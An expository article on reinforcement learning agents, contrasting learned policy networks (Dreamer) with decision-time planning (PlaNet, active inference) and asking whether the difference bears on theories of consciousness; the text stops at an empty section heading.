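# Learned policies and decision-time planning in artificial agents, and whether the difference bears on consciousness

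## What is the difference between a learned reaction and a decision worked out on the spot?

An artificial agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions, usually to collect as much reward as it can. Examples include chess programs and the controllers of walking robots. Some agents react by passing the current situation through a trained neural network, which outputs an action. Others plan by computing, at the moment of choice, what the available actions would probably lead to. A commuter driving the usual road home is doing something like reacting, but if she finds the road closed and compares two detours, she is closer to planning.

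People also tend to describe the two drives differently. The commuter may remember hardly any of the usual turns but pay full attention when the road is closed. Some theories that explain the mind in terms of prediction tie conscious processing to the kind of looking ahead involved in planning a detour. If they are right, how an artificial agent chooses its actions might bear on whether it is conscious. Judging that requires a clear account of the two kinds of computation, which are harder to separate than the commuting example suggests.

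### States, models and policies

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of how agents learn from reward, describes the basic loop. At time $t$, the agent uses a policy $\pi$ to choose an action based on its internal state $s_t$, so $a_t = \pi(s_t)$. The agent then receives a new observation from the environment and uses it to update its state. A single observation rarely contains enough information. For example, one camera frame shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. The agent therefore learns to keep a compact summary of its observations, which researchers call its latent state.

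Many agents also learn a world model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a system that takes the current latent state and an action, and assigns probabilities to the next latent state, the next observation and the reward. A world model like this, which specifies how observations arise, is a generative model.

The word "policy" means different things in reinforcement learning and active inference. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a mapping from states to actions, so it covers every situation the agent might meet. In active inference, a framework from neuroscience that treats both perception and action as inference, a policy is usually one candidate sequence of actions, such as "left, left, straight on". Standard active inference agents list every such sequence and score each one, as Millidge explains in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine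 Learning and Neuroscience* (2021). The number of sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so four possible actions over ten steps make more than a million policies.

### Inference done once for all cases, or afresh for each

We can describe both kinds of agent as doing approximate Bayesian inference, which means reasoning from evidence back to its probable causes. Suppose a robot's camera shows a blurred shape that is either a bag or a dog. In the robot's model, the probability before seeing the image was 10 percent for a dog and 90 percent for a bag. A dog would produce this blur 60 percent of the time, and a bag 20 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each object's prior probability by how often it would produce the blur, giving 0.06 for the dog and 0.18 for the bag, then rescales the results to add up to one. The updated probability of a dog, called the posterior,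 is 25 percent.

With two possible causes this is easy. With thousands of continuous unknowns the rescaling step becomes intractable, so programs choose a simple family of distributions $q$, such as bell curves, and look for the member closest to the true posterior. The score that guides the search is the variational free energy:

$$F(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(z) - \log p(x,z)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big) - \log p(x)$$

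Here $x$ is the observation, $z$ is its hidden cause, and KL measures the mismatch between two distributions (it is zero when they agree and never negative). A program can compute the middle expression from its own model. Minimizing $F$ is useful because $\log p(x)$ in the expression on the right does not depend on $q$, so any fall in $F$ brings $q$ closer to the posterior. For the blurred shape, $F$ is 1.43 nats for the correct belief and 1.57 nats for a fifty-fifty guess. Nats are the counterpart of bits for natural logarithms.

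Iterative inference takes the observation at hand, starts from a rough guess, and adjusts the parameters $\lambda$ of $q$ step by step until $F$ stops falling. For the next observation it starts again. Amortized inference trains a function $f_\phi$, normally a neural network, that maps any observation straight to the parameters:

$$\text{iterative: } \lambda^*(x) = \arg\min_{\lambda} F(x,\lambda) \qquad \text{amortized: } \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[F(x, f_\phi(x))\big]$$

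The amortized method optimizes the network's weights over a whole dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and it finishes before the agent meets the case in question. Millidge points out that if $q$ is a bell curve, the iterative method tunes the mean and variance directly, while the amortized method gets them from the network's output. Amortization is attractive because it reduces the computation needed for each new case. Without it, according to *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), every new observation poses "a completely new optimization problem".

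Because one function has to handle every case, its answer in any particular case may be less accurate than the one a separate search would have found. This loss of accuracy is called the amortization gap. A network that output "fifty-fifty" for the blurred shape would have a gap of 0.14 nats in that case.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured the amortization gap in models that compress images into a few hidden variables and reconstruct them. For each image in a sample, they discarded the trained network's answer and optimized the parameters for that image alone. They also measured the approximation gap, the loss that remains even after the best search because the family $q$ is too simple to match the posterior. On handwritten digits the two gaps were about equal, at 1.34 nats for amortization and 1.43 for approximation. On small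 color photographs the amortization gap was 37.47 nats and the approximation gap was 14.75, so most of the error on these harder images came from the shared network.

The size of this gap depends on the network. When Cremer and colleagues enlarged theirs, the gap on digits fell to 1.11. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) studies a family of models that pool information from $n$ data points. In these models, one component of the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ if the network averages its inputs, and in proportion to $1/n^2$ if it also tracks how they vary together. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) adds a second network that adjusts the first network's weights for each input, without any repeated search. Amortized inference therefore need not be crude, and a small error on a given case does not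 show which method produced the answer.

### How choosing an action becomes inference

Inference looks for something hidden, and an action is not hidden. It is still to be chosen. The approach known as control as inference gets around this by adding an invented variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ for each time step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal". Its probability rises exponentially with reward:

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) \propto \exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

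Nothing in the environment corresponds to $\mathcal{O}_t$. It is a weighting device, and a trajectory whose rewards add up to $R$ receives the weight $\exp(R)$. The agent then treats optimality as if it were an observation and infers which actions probably came with it. This is planning as inference in its general form. (Active inference agents use a different score, expected free energy, which also rewards gaining information.)

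Exact inference is again out of reach, so the agent works with a bound. Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, assume that all actions are equally likely beforehand and require $q$ to use the same model of the environment as $p$. The terms for the environment then cancel, and apart from a constant this remains:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \mathbf{H}\big[q(a_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T})\big]$$

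The agent maximizes expected reward plus the entropy (randomness) of its actions. If it makes a single choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, always picking the better one scores 1 for reward and 0 for entropy. Picking it 73 percent of the time scores 0.73 for reward and 0.58 for entropy, for a total of 1.31, the highest possible. Multiplying the rewards by a larger number moves the best mixture closer to always picking the better action.

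The agent has to keep its model of the environment fixed so that it can infer its own actions from success without also inferring good luck. Murphy gives the example of a lottery. If "optimal" means winning, and the agent may revise all of its beliefs on the assumption that it has won, it will conclude that its ticket is likely to win.

The same two procedures apply when choosing an action is treated as inference. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classifies a trained policy network as amortized inference, because it maps a state directly to a distribution over actions, and standard planners as iterative inference. A common planner, the cross-entropy method, draws random action sequences from a bell curve, simulates each with a model, refits the curve to the best ones, and repeats. The agent carries out the first action of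 the resulting sequence and then usually plans again. One planner that Millidge built simulated 500 sequences of seven actions in each of ten rounds, or 5,000 simulated futures for every action taken, while a policy network needs only one pass.

Millidge and colleagues add a second distinction, whether the agent infers a single action or a whole plan. Ordinary policy networks infer single actions by amortization, and ordinary planners infer whole plans by iteration. Some methods from control theory refine a single-state policy iteratively. Their scheme listed no methods for the remaining combination, a network that maps a state directly to a complete sequence of actions. They compared this combination to the fixed action patterns of animals, in which a stimulus triggers a whole sequence of behavior.

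The amortization gap partly carries over to policy networks. *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (Marino, Piché and colleagues, 2020) examined networks that control simulated robot bodies and found that their choices fell short of the best available for a given state. This shortfall had only a minor effect on performance after training, but it made the agents explore less well during training. A more serious limit is that the goal shapes the network only during training. If the goal changes, the network keeps producing the actions it learned for the old one until it is retrained, whereas a planner can immediately score the same simulated futures against the new goal.

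However, Millidge reported in 2021 that learned policies generally ended up performing better than planners, the opposite of what the gap predicts. He suggested that this was because a whole plan is harder to infer than a single action, and because planners at the time could represent only very simple distributions over plans.

### Three distinctions that people run together

"Amortized", "model-free" and "does not plan" describe different properties, though they overlap. Millidge maps amortized inference onto model-free methods and iterative inference onto model-based ones, "rather cleanly (although not perfectly)". The imperfect fit matters here because one of these properties might be relevant to a theory of consciousness even if the others are not.

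Control is amortized or iterative depending on how the agent arrives at the action, and model-free or model-based depending on whether the agent has a model of how the environment changes. Model-based agents also differ in when they run their simulations, a distinction Murphy discusses at length. In decision-time planning, the agent simulates futures to choose its next action. In background planning, it simulates them during training to improve a policy network, which later acts without simulation.

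Murphy classifies Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy network on imagined trajectories, as background planning. Dreamer uses a model in training, but its decisions are amortized, meaning that the trained network produces them without further planning. Its predecessor, PlaNet, used a learned model to plan at decision time. QT-Opt, a robotic grasping system that Marino and colleagues describe, reverses Dreamer's combination. It searches iteratively for the action with the highest learned value when it acts, but never simulates what would happen next.

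| Method | How it finds the action | Model of the environment | When it simulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | one pass through a policy network | none | never |
| QT-Opt | iterative search over learned values | none | never |
| Dreamer | one pass through a policy network | learned | during training |
| PlaNet | iterative search over action sequences | learned | at each decision |
| Random shooting | scores a batch of random sequences once | given or learned | at each decision |

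Random shooting, in the last row, plans at decision time without improving its answer over several steps. The standard active inference agent, which scores a complete list, is similar in this respect.

Planners also rely on amortization. The model a planner uses is usually a network trained on past experience, and in many agents so is the encoder that turns observations into latent states. "Iterative" describes one inference in an agent, here the choice of action, and other inferences in the same agent may be amortized. Some agents also use a policy network to give the planner its starting point. Tschantz and colleagues, who built one such agent, suggest that the gradual shift of control from planner to network could model how people form habits.

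### What "conscious" and "predictive" mean

Philosophers use "conscious" in at least two senses. Processing is conscious in the sense of experience if there is something it is like to undergo it, as there is when tasting coffee. Information is conscious in the sense of access if it is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Access is much easier to test, since an experimenter can ask people what they noticed or observe how they use it. A finding about access supports a conclusion about experience only with a further argument that the two occur together. Here, "conscious processing" without qualification means processing that is conscious in the sense of experience.

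Predictive theories of the mind, of which predictive coding is a prominent example, hold that the brain maintains a generative model of what causes its sensory input, and revises its estimates of those causes when its predictions don't match the input. Murphy describes the usual mathematical form of predictive coding as an image-compressing model of the kind Cremer and colleagues studied, but without amortization, because it searches for the hidden causes anew for each input. Some versions of predictive coding do use amortization.

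To be a theory of consciousness, a predictive theory has to specify which part or property of the process makes it conscious. This might be how far ahead the model represents the future, or how many alternative futures it represents. Dreamer and PlaNet both have models that predict, so prediction alone gives no reason to treat them differently.

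## How does Dreamer choose an action?

Dreamer and PlaNet learn nearly the same world model, but PlaNet runs simulations to choose its next action, whereas Dreamer runs them only to train the policy network that chooses its actions.

*Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dreamer and tested it mainly on simulated robot bodies, which it controls from small camera images. The agent begins with five episodes of random actions in its memory. It then repeats three phases: it fits a world model to the stored experience, trains an actor and a critic on trajectories that the model generates, and acts in the environment to collect more experience. The actor is the policy network, and the critic is a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

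### Learning the world model

Three parts of the world model matter for control. In the notation below, $q$ marks estimates that use the current observation $o_t$, and $p$ marks the model's predictions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{representation model:}\quad & s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\\
\text{transition model:}\quad & s_t \sim p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\\
\text{reward model:}\quad & r_t \sim p_\theta(r_t \mid s_t)
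\end{aligned}$$

The representation model estimates the latent state $s_t$ using the current image. The transition model predicts the same state without the image, so it can also predict future states. *DreamTest* (2026) calls the estimate made with the image a posterior and the prediction made without it a prior, and says that imagination uses the prior.

For each update, the program draws 50 stored sequences of 50 steps. A further network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct each image from the latent state, which forces the state to retain information about the scene. Training adjusts all of these networks to increase

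$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}_q \sum_t \Big[\log p_\theta(o_t \mid s_t) + \log p_\theta(r_t \mid s_t) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\|\,p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms are higher when the model reconstructs images and rewards accurately. The last term penalizes differences between the state estimated with the image and the state predicted without it. On the robot tasks $\beta$ is 1, so $\mathcal{J}$ is the variational free energy with its sign reversed, summed over a sequence, except that the program ignores differences smaller than 3 nats. Dreamer therefore minimizes free energy while it learns its model, but not when it picks an action.

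### Training the actor and critic on imagined trajectories

The world model's weights now stay fixed while the actor and critic learn. Starting from each of the 2,500 latent states in the batch, the actor outputs an action, the transition model predicts the next state, and the reward model predicts the reward. This cycle repeats for 15 steps. The resulting imagined trajectory takes little compute to produce because it consists of latent states rather than images. One update uses 37,500 imagined steps, and the agent makes 100 updates between real episodes, for a total of 3.75 million imagined steps.

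Fifteen steps don't reach very far. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps and Dreamer repeats each action twice, so an imagined trajectory covers 30 of them. The critic fills in the rest. If the program adds up $k$ imagined rewards and then relies on the critic's estimate $v$, the value of the starting state is

$$V^{k}(s_\tau) = \sum_{n=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{n} r_{\tau+n} + \gamma^{k}\, v(s_{\tau+k})$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A small $k$ leans heavily on a critic that may be wrong. A large $k$ leans on a long chain of random samples. The λ-return is a compromise, a weighted average over every $k$ up to the horizon $H$:

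$$V_\lambda(s_\tau) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{H-1}\lambda^{k-1}V^{k}(s_\tau) + \lambda^{H-1}V^{H}(s_\tau)$$

Suppose a robot arm reaches for a cup in a three-step imagined trajectory. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, because only the third state counts as touching the cup. The critic assigns values of 2, 4 and 5 to the three states after the starting state. The calculation below uses Dreamer's settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$.

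| Imagined rewards used ($k$) | Discounted rewards | Discounted critic estimate | $V^k$ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 | 3.92 | 0.0475 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 | 5.83 | 0.9025 | 5.26 |

The λ-return is 5.55. In another trajectory, the arm earns rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and ends up somewhere useless, with critic values of 1, 0 and 0. The λ-return of this second trajectory is 1.99. It would rank higher if the program counted only the rewards inside the three steps, which total 2 against the first trajectory's 1, but including the critic's values reverses the ranking.

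The actor, with weights $\phi$, and the critic, with weights $\psi$, then learn from these numbers:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} V_\lambda(s_\tau)\Big] \qquad\qquad \min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+H} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(v_\psi(s_\tau) - V_\lambda(s_\tau)\big)^2\Big]$$

Training moves the critic's value estimates toward the λ-returns and adjusts the actor's weights to raise those returns. Because neural networks produce the imagined actions, states, rewards and values, the program can work backward through a trajectory and calculate how a small change in the actor's weights would alter the returns. So even during training, Dreamer generates one future from each starting state and uses it to adjust the actor, rather than generating several and keeping the best.

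### What happens at the moment of action

When Dreamer acts, it does two things:

$$s_t \sim q_\theta(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad\qquad a_t \sim \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Dreamer updates its latent state from the last state, the last action and the new image. It feeds that state to the actor $\pi_\phi$, which outputs a probability distribution over actions, and then samples an action from that distribution. (While gathering experience, the 2019 agent instead added random noise to the most likely action so that it would explore.) Dreamer does not simulate futures or compare alternatives when choosing. The distribution assigns probabilities to many actions, but the agent has not predicted the outcome of any of them.

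The latent state has two components, a recurrent state $h_t$ and a random sample $z_t$:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \qquad\qquad z_t \sim q_\theta(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

Between steps, the agent keeps $h$, $z$ and its last action, but no earlier images. In the version Dreamer took from PlaNet, $h$ is a list of 200 numbers and $z$ is a list of 30. Oh (2026) explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that the recurrent state lets the agent retain information missing from the current observation. In one robot task, for instance, a cart can slide out of the camera's view, and the agent has to remember it. The design has no place to store a list of intended actions or scores for possible outcomes.

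The function $f_\theta$ belongs to the transition model, so part of the world model does run when Dreamer acts. It brings the agent's summary of the past up to the present, just before the new image comes in, but doesn't predict beyond that. Deleting the reward model, the critic and the image decoder from a fully trained Dreamer wouldn't change any of its actions.

Dreamer's perception, its estimate of the current state, is amortized like its choice of action. A trained encoder outputs the mean and spread of $z_t$ in one pass. The latent state changes at every time step to take in a new observation, but Dreamer never processes the same observation again to improve its estimate.

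Dreamer's training continues after the agent starts acting. Hafner and colleagues describe the three phases as running throughout the agent's lifetime, either in turn or in parallel. A Dreamer that is still learning acts for an episode, simulates millions of steps, and acts again with a slightly different actor. The simulations start from stored states and are used to update the actor's weights, not to choose the agent's current action.

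### How PlaNet uses a similar model

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet a year before Dreamer. PlaNet has the same kind of recurrent model and a one-pass encoder, but no actor or critic. It chooses actions with the cross-entropy method.

PlaNet runs ten rounds of search for each decision. Each round simulates 1,000 sequences of 12 actions and refits the bell curve to the 100 sequences with the highest predicted reward. That makes 120,000 simulated steps per decision. After the next observation, the agent discards its plan and starts over from the same uninformative curve, because a search that began from the old plan could get stuck near it.

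| | Dreamer (2019) | PlaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the state | one pass through an encoder | one pass through an encoder |
| Choosing the action | one pass through the actor | ten rounds of search |
| Simulated steps per decision | 0 | 120,000 |
| Rewards beyond the horizon | critic's estimate, used in training | ignored |
| Carried to the next step | $h$, $z$ and the last action | $h$, $z$ and the last action |

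PlaNet carries no plan forward either, so the two agents have the same memory. They differ in how they get from the state estimate to an action. When Hafner and colleagues replaced PlaNet's repeated refinement with a single batch of 1,000 random action sequences and took the best one, the agent did worse on all six tasks they tried.

Even during training, when Dreamer does simulate, it needs less computing than PlaNet. It imagines 3.75 million steps per episode of 500 decisions, or 7,500 per decision, which is one-sixteenth of PlaNet's figure. In the 2019 experiments, Dreamer needed about 3 hours of computing per million time steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet.

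### Why Dreamer scored higher in 2019

Hafner and colleagues compared the agents on 20 visual control tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. After 5 million time steps, Dreamer averaged 823 and PlaNet 332. D4PG, then the strongest model-free agent on these tasks, averaged 786 after 100 million steps. (D4PG had results for only 18 of the tasks. Dreamer's average on those 18 was 814.)

It is tempting to conclude that a learned reaction beats planning on the spot. The experiment doesn't support that much, for two reasons.

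One is a setting called action repeat, the number of time steps for which the agent holds each action. PlaNet's original experiments used a different value for each task, between 2 and 8. For the 2019 comparison, the researchers fixed it at 2 for every task to avoid tuning. A plan of 12 actions covers 96 time steps at a setting of 8, but only 24 at a setting of 2. On the six tasks that appear in both papers, PlaNet averaged 816 in its original form and 529 in the rerun, and most of the drop came from the four tasks whose setting had changed. Dreamer averaged 848 on the same six. Its lead over the tuned PlaNet is only 32 points, although PlaNet had the advantage of tuning and Dreamer did not.

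The other reason is the critic. PlaNet doesn't have one, so it adds up rewards only as far as its horizon and ignores any that come later. This does little harm in tasks such as walking, where good movements are rewarded at once, and PlaNet scored 945 to Dreamer's 962. It matters much more in tasks such as swinging up a two-link pendulum, where the agent has to build up momentum for a long time before it gets any reward. PlaNet scored 3 there and Dreamer scored 365.

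To test what made the difference, the researchers also trained an actor on imagined rewards alone, without a critic. Like Dreamer, this agent chooses each action with one pass through a network, but like PlaNet, it doesn't account for rewards beyond its horizon. With the horizon set to 20 steps, the full Dreamer beat the alternatives on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on four. It was also much less sensitive to the length of the horizon, because the critic estimates the rewards that come after it. If reward arrived at a constant rate forever, the first 15 steps would contain only 14 percent of the discounted total at $\gamma = 0.99$, and the critic would have to estimate the other 86 percent.

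So a large part of Dreamer's advantage came from using a critic to estimate rewards in the distant future. That doesn't depend on whether the agent plans when it acts, since a planner can use a critic too, and several later ones do.

### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced the original Dreamer's bell-curve latent states with categorical ones, which take one of a fixed set of values, and moved on to Atari games. DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a staged curriculum. It found its first diamond after 30 million steps, or 17 days of playing time, according to the project page for *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*.

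DreamerV3 does not plan when it acts. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) write in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that they sample actions from the actor "without lookahead". Their earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), has "without lookahead planning". DreamerV3 relies on its critic even more than before. It imagines 16 steps with a discount factor of 0.997, so under a constant reward about 95 percent of the discounted total would lie beyond the horizon, where the critic must estimate it. The actor also learns differently. Training makes an imagined action more probable if its λ-return exceeded the critic's estimate and less probable if it fell short, with a small bonus for randomness.

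Dreamer 4 is a larger departure. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent model with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The agent's network reads the most recent 192 frames (9.6 seconds of play) instead of compressing the past into a recurrent state, and it loses anything older.

The researchers trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game. The transformer first learned to predict the video, and the agent then learned to imitate the players. Finally, the agent practiced on imagined trajectories, with the transformer frozen and only the small policy and value networks attached to it still learning. The transformer generates each imagined frame in four refinement passes, so Dreamer 4's imagination is itself iterative. When the agent plays the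 real game, the frames come from the game instead of the transformer.

Collecting a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it by learning from recorded data alone, and it succeeded in 0.7 percent of 1,000 episodes, each an hour long. Before it practiced in imagination, it never collected one. The practice also raised its success rate at getting an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine a diamond, from 16.9 to 29 percent.

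The researchers supplied the order of the steps in this long chain of actions, so its length doesn't show that the agent plans ahead. During evaluation, the agent followed a fixed list of 25 subtasks, from gathering logs to mining the diamond. Hafner and colleagues describe a policy network that chooses each action from the transformer's output, and they describe no search. They don't explicitly rule out lookahead, whereas the DreamerV3 papers do. However, *LaLa-World* (2026) places every Dreamer generation through 2025 among the agents that train an actor and critic on imagined trajectories, in contrast to PlaNet. Zidan and colleagues call the result of this kind of training a "reactive policy".

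*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four general-purpose agents defeated the game's final boss in a little over 27 hours. The agents made plans and wrote 2,783 programs to control their players through a software library, whereas Dreamer 4 chooses mouse and keyboard actions from raw pixels.

*Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether DreamerV3 and two related agents can use model-based reinforcement learning at test time, after their usual training has ended. An agent that continued to train on imagined trajectories after deployment would update its actor between decisions. This would still differ from PlaNet's method, which keeps its networks fixed and searches for its next action.

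## How does an active inference agent choose an action?

PlaNet searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted reward. A standard active inference agent also evaluates sequences of actions when choosing, but it scores them by expected free energy, which reflects both how much information a sequence is likely to provide and how good its outcomes are likely to be. Such an agent may take a detour to read a sign, even though reading signs earns no reward.

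In active inference, a policy is a candidate sequence of actions. A belief is a probability distribution that the program stores and updates, and calling it a belief does not imply that the agent experiences anything.

### The parts of the agent

*Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard agent, which deals with a finite number of states, observations and actions. Its generative model has five parts, usually labeled A to E. The table shows these parts for a T-maze, a common test in this field. A rat starts in the middle of the maze. One upper arm usually gives food and the other usually gives a shock, and a sign in the bottom arm shows which arm is which.

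| Part | What it specifies | In the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| A: likelihood | how probable each observation is in each state | the sign points to the good arm |
| B: transitions | how each action changes the state | going left puts the rat in the left arm, and the good arm stays where it is |
| C: preferences | which observations the agent favors | food over a shock |
| D: initial beliefs | what the agent assumes at the start | the good arm is equally likely to be left or right |
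| E: prior over policies | which action sequences the agent favors before scoring them | none, or a habit of going left |

C is unusual because it expresses the agent's preferences as predictions, with no separate reward signal. Preferring food means assigning a high probability to observing food, so a good policy makes this prediction come true. A designer can convert rewards into such preferences by making $P(o)$ proportional to $\exp(r(o))$, much as control-as-inference methods do.

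### One decision, step by step

The agent first works out what state it is in. In the simplest case, it applies Bayes' rule once to combine the state predicted from the last action with the new observation. The standard agent keeps beliefs about the state at every time step, past and future, with a separate set for each policy. These beliefs depend on one another, because a sign that the rat reads now is also evidence about where the food was a moment ago. *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020) describes how the program adjusts the belief about each time step in turn, given its current beliefs about the neighboring steps, and repeats this until the beliefs stop changing. This is iterative inference in the full sense, and it minimizes variational free energy.

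Next, the agent predicts what would happen under each policy $\pi$. It runs its beliefs forward through the transitions to get the probable states, then through the likelihood to get the probable observations:

$$Q(s_{\tau}\mid\pi) = \sum_{s_{\tau-1}} P(s_{\tau}\mid s_{\tau-1}, a_{\tau-1})\,Q(s_{\tau-1}\mid\pi) \qquad\quad Q(o_\tau\mid\pi) = \sum_{s_\tau} P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)\,Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)$$

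It then gives each policy a score $G(\pi)$, the expected free energy. For longer policies, according to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), the agent accumulates expected free energy over the successive actions. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$Q(\pi) \propto E(\pi)\,\exp\big(-F(\pi) - \gamma\, G(\pi)\big)$$

$E(\pi)$ is the prior over policies, which can encode a habit. $F(\pi)$ measures how badly a policy fits the observations so far. At the start of a trial it is the same for every policy, so it cancels out. The precision $\gamma$ is the agent's confidence in its scores. When $\gamma$ is near zero, the agent follows its prior, and when $\gamma$ is very large, it almost always picks the policy with the lowest $G$.

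Finally, the agent combines the policies to choose its next action, giving more weight to the more probable ones. It carries out only that action, receives a new observation, and repeats the process.

### Two ways to write the score

Expected free energy has two common forms. For a single future time step they are

$$\begin{aligned}
G &= \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[\mathbf{H}[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}\\[4pt]
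&= -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\log P(o)\big]}_{\text{preferred outcomes}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{information gain}}
\end{aligned}$$

A lower score is better. In the first form, risk is the mismatch between the observations the agent predicts and those it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain an observation would remain even if the agent knew the true state. Friston and colleagues give the example of switching on a light in a dark room, which reduces ambiguity. In the second form, the agent adds up how strongly it prefers the outcomes it expects and how much it expects to learn from them. This expected learning, called information gain, is the average distance between its beliefs before and after the observation.

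The two forms give the same number if the preferences concern observations and the agent would update its beliefs exactly. In some versions, the preferences concern hidden states instead, and the score then stays the same or rises. There are now enough variants that Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, set out to formalize the problem of deriving them from a single definition. Agents that are unsure how their world works also earn credit for learning how it works, a kind of information gain that researchers call novelty.

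### The T-maze in numbers

Suppose the sign always points to the good arm. The good arm gives food 90 percent of the time and a shock otherwise, and the bad arm does the reverse. The rat can observe food, a shock, a sign pointing left or a sign pointing right. Assume preferences of 2 for food, 0 for either sign and −2 for a shock. As probabilities, these preferences are 77.6 percent for food, 10.5 percent for each sign and 1.4 percent for a shock.

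Before reading the sign, the rat thinks either arm is equally likely to be the good one, an uncertainty of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and reading the sign removes all of it. (A sign that was right 95 percent of the time, as in the simulations of Friston and colleagues, would remove 0.495 nats.) Going left also reduces the uncertainty, because food there suggests that left is the good arm. But a good arm sometimes gives a shock, so the visit removes only 0.368 nats.

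| | Read the sign | Go left |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1.561 | 1.561 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.325 |
| **Expected free energy** | **1.561** | **1.886** |
| Minus expected log preference | 2.254 | 2.254 |
| Information gain, subtracted | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| **Expected free energy** | **1.561** | **1.886** |

Going left offers an even chance of food or a shock, and the agent's preferences for those two outcomes average out to its preference for a sign. An agent that cared only about its preferences would be indifferent. The sign scores 0.325 nats better because it is more informative or, in the other form, because it is less ambiguous.

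Going right scores the same as going left. The probabilities then depend on the precision and on any habit. In the table below, "habit" means that the prior probability is 60 percent for going left and 20 percent for each of the other two options.

| Precision | Prior | Read the sign | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | 40.9% | 29.5% | 29.5% |
| 4 | equal | 64.7% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
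| 1 | habit | 25.7% | 55.7% | 18.6% |
| 4 | habit | 47.9% | 39.1% | 13.0% |

The habit prevails unless precision is high enough for the scores to override it. In the 2016 scheme, the agent infers its precision and can also acquire a habit by observing its own choices.

If the rat reads a sign pointing left, it has nothing more to learn about the arms. The scores become 0.654 for going left, 2.254 for reading the sign again and 3.854 for going right. With equal priors, the rat goes left 80.5 percent of the time at a precision of 1 and 99.8 percent of the time at a precision of 4.

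### How much is information worth?

An active inference agent measures preferences and information in the same unit. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue that the two are therefore weighted equally, whereas other methods need an exploration bonus that someone has to tune. Equal weighting matched or beat planning for reward alone at the same horizon. However, in three of the five tasks for which they report the best weight, halving the weight on information would have earned more reward. The agent gathered too much information in a task where the penalty for a mistake was no larger than the reward for a success.

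Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, point out that the weight is still present in the scale of the preferences, which the designer chooses. The T-maze illustrates this. If the shock is made milder, so that food is worth 2 and a shock −1, going left beats checking the sign by 0.175 nats. If both numbers are then halved, checking the sign wins by 0.075 nats, even though the rat still likes food twice as much as it dislikes shocks. An agent's curiosity therefore depends partly on the scale of its preferences.

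### Planning at decision time without iterating

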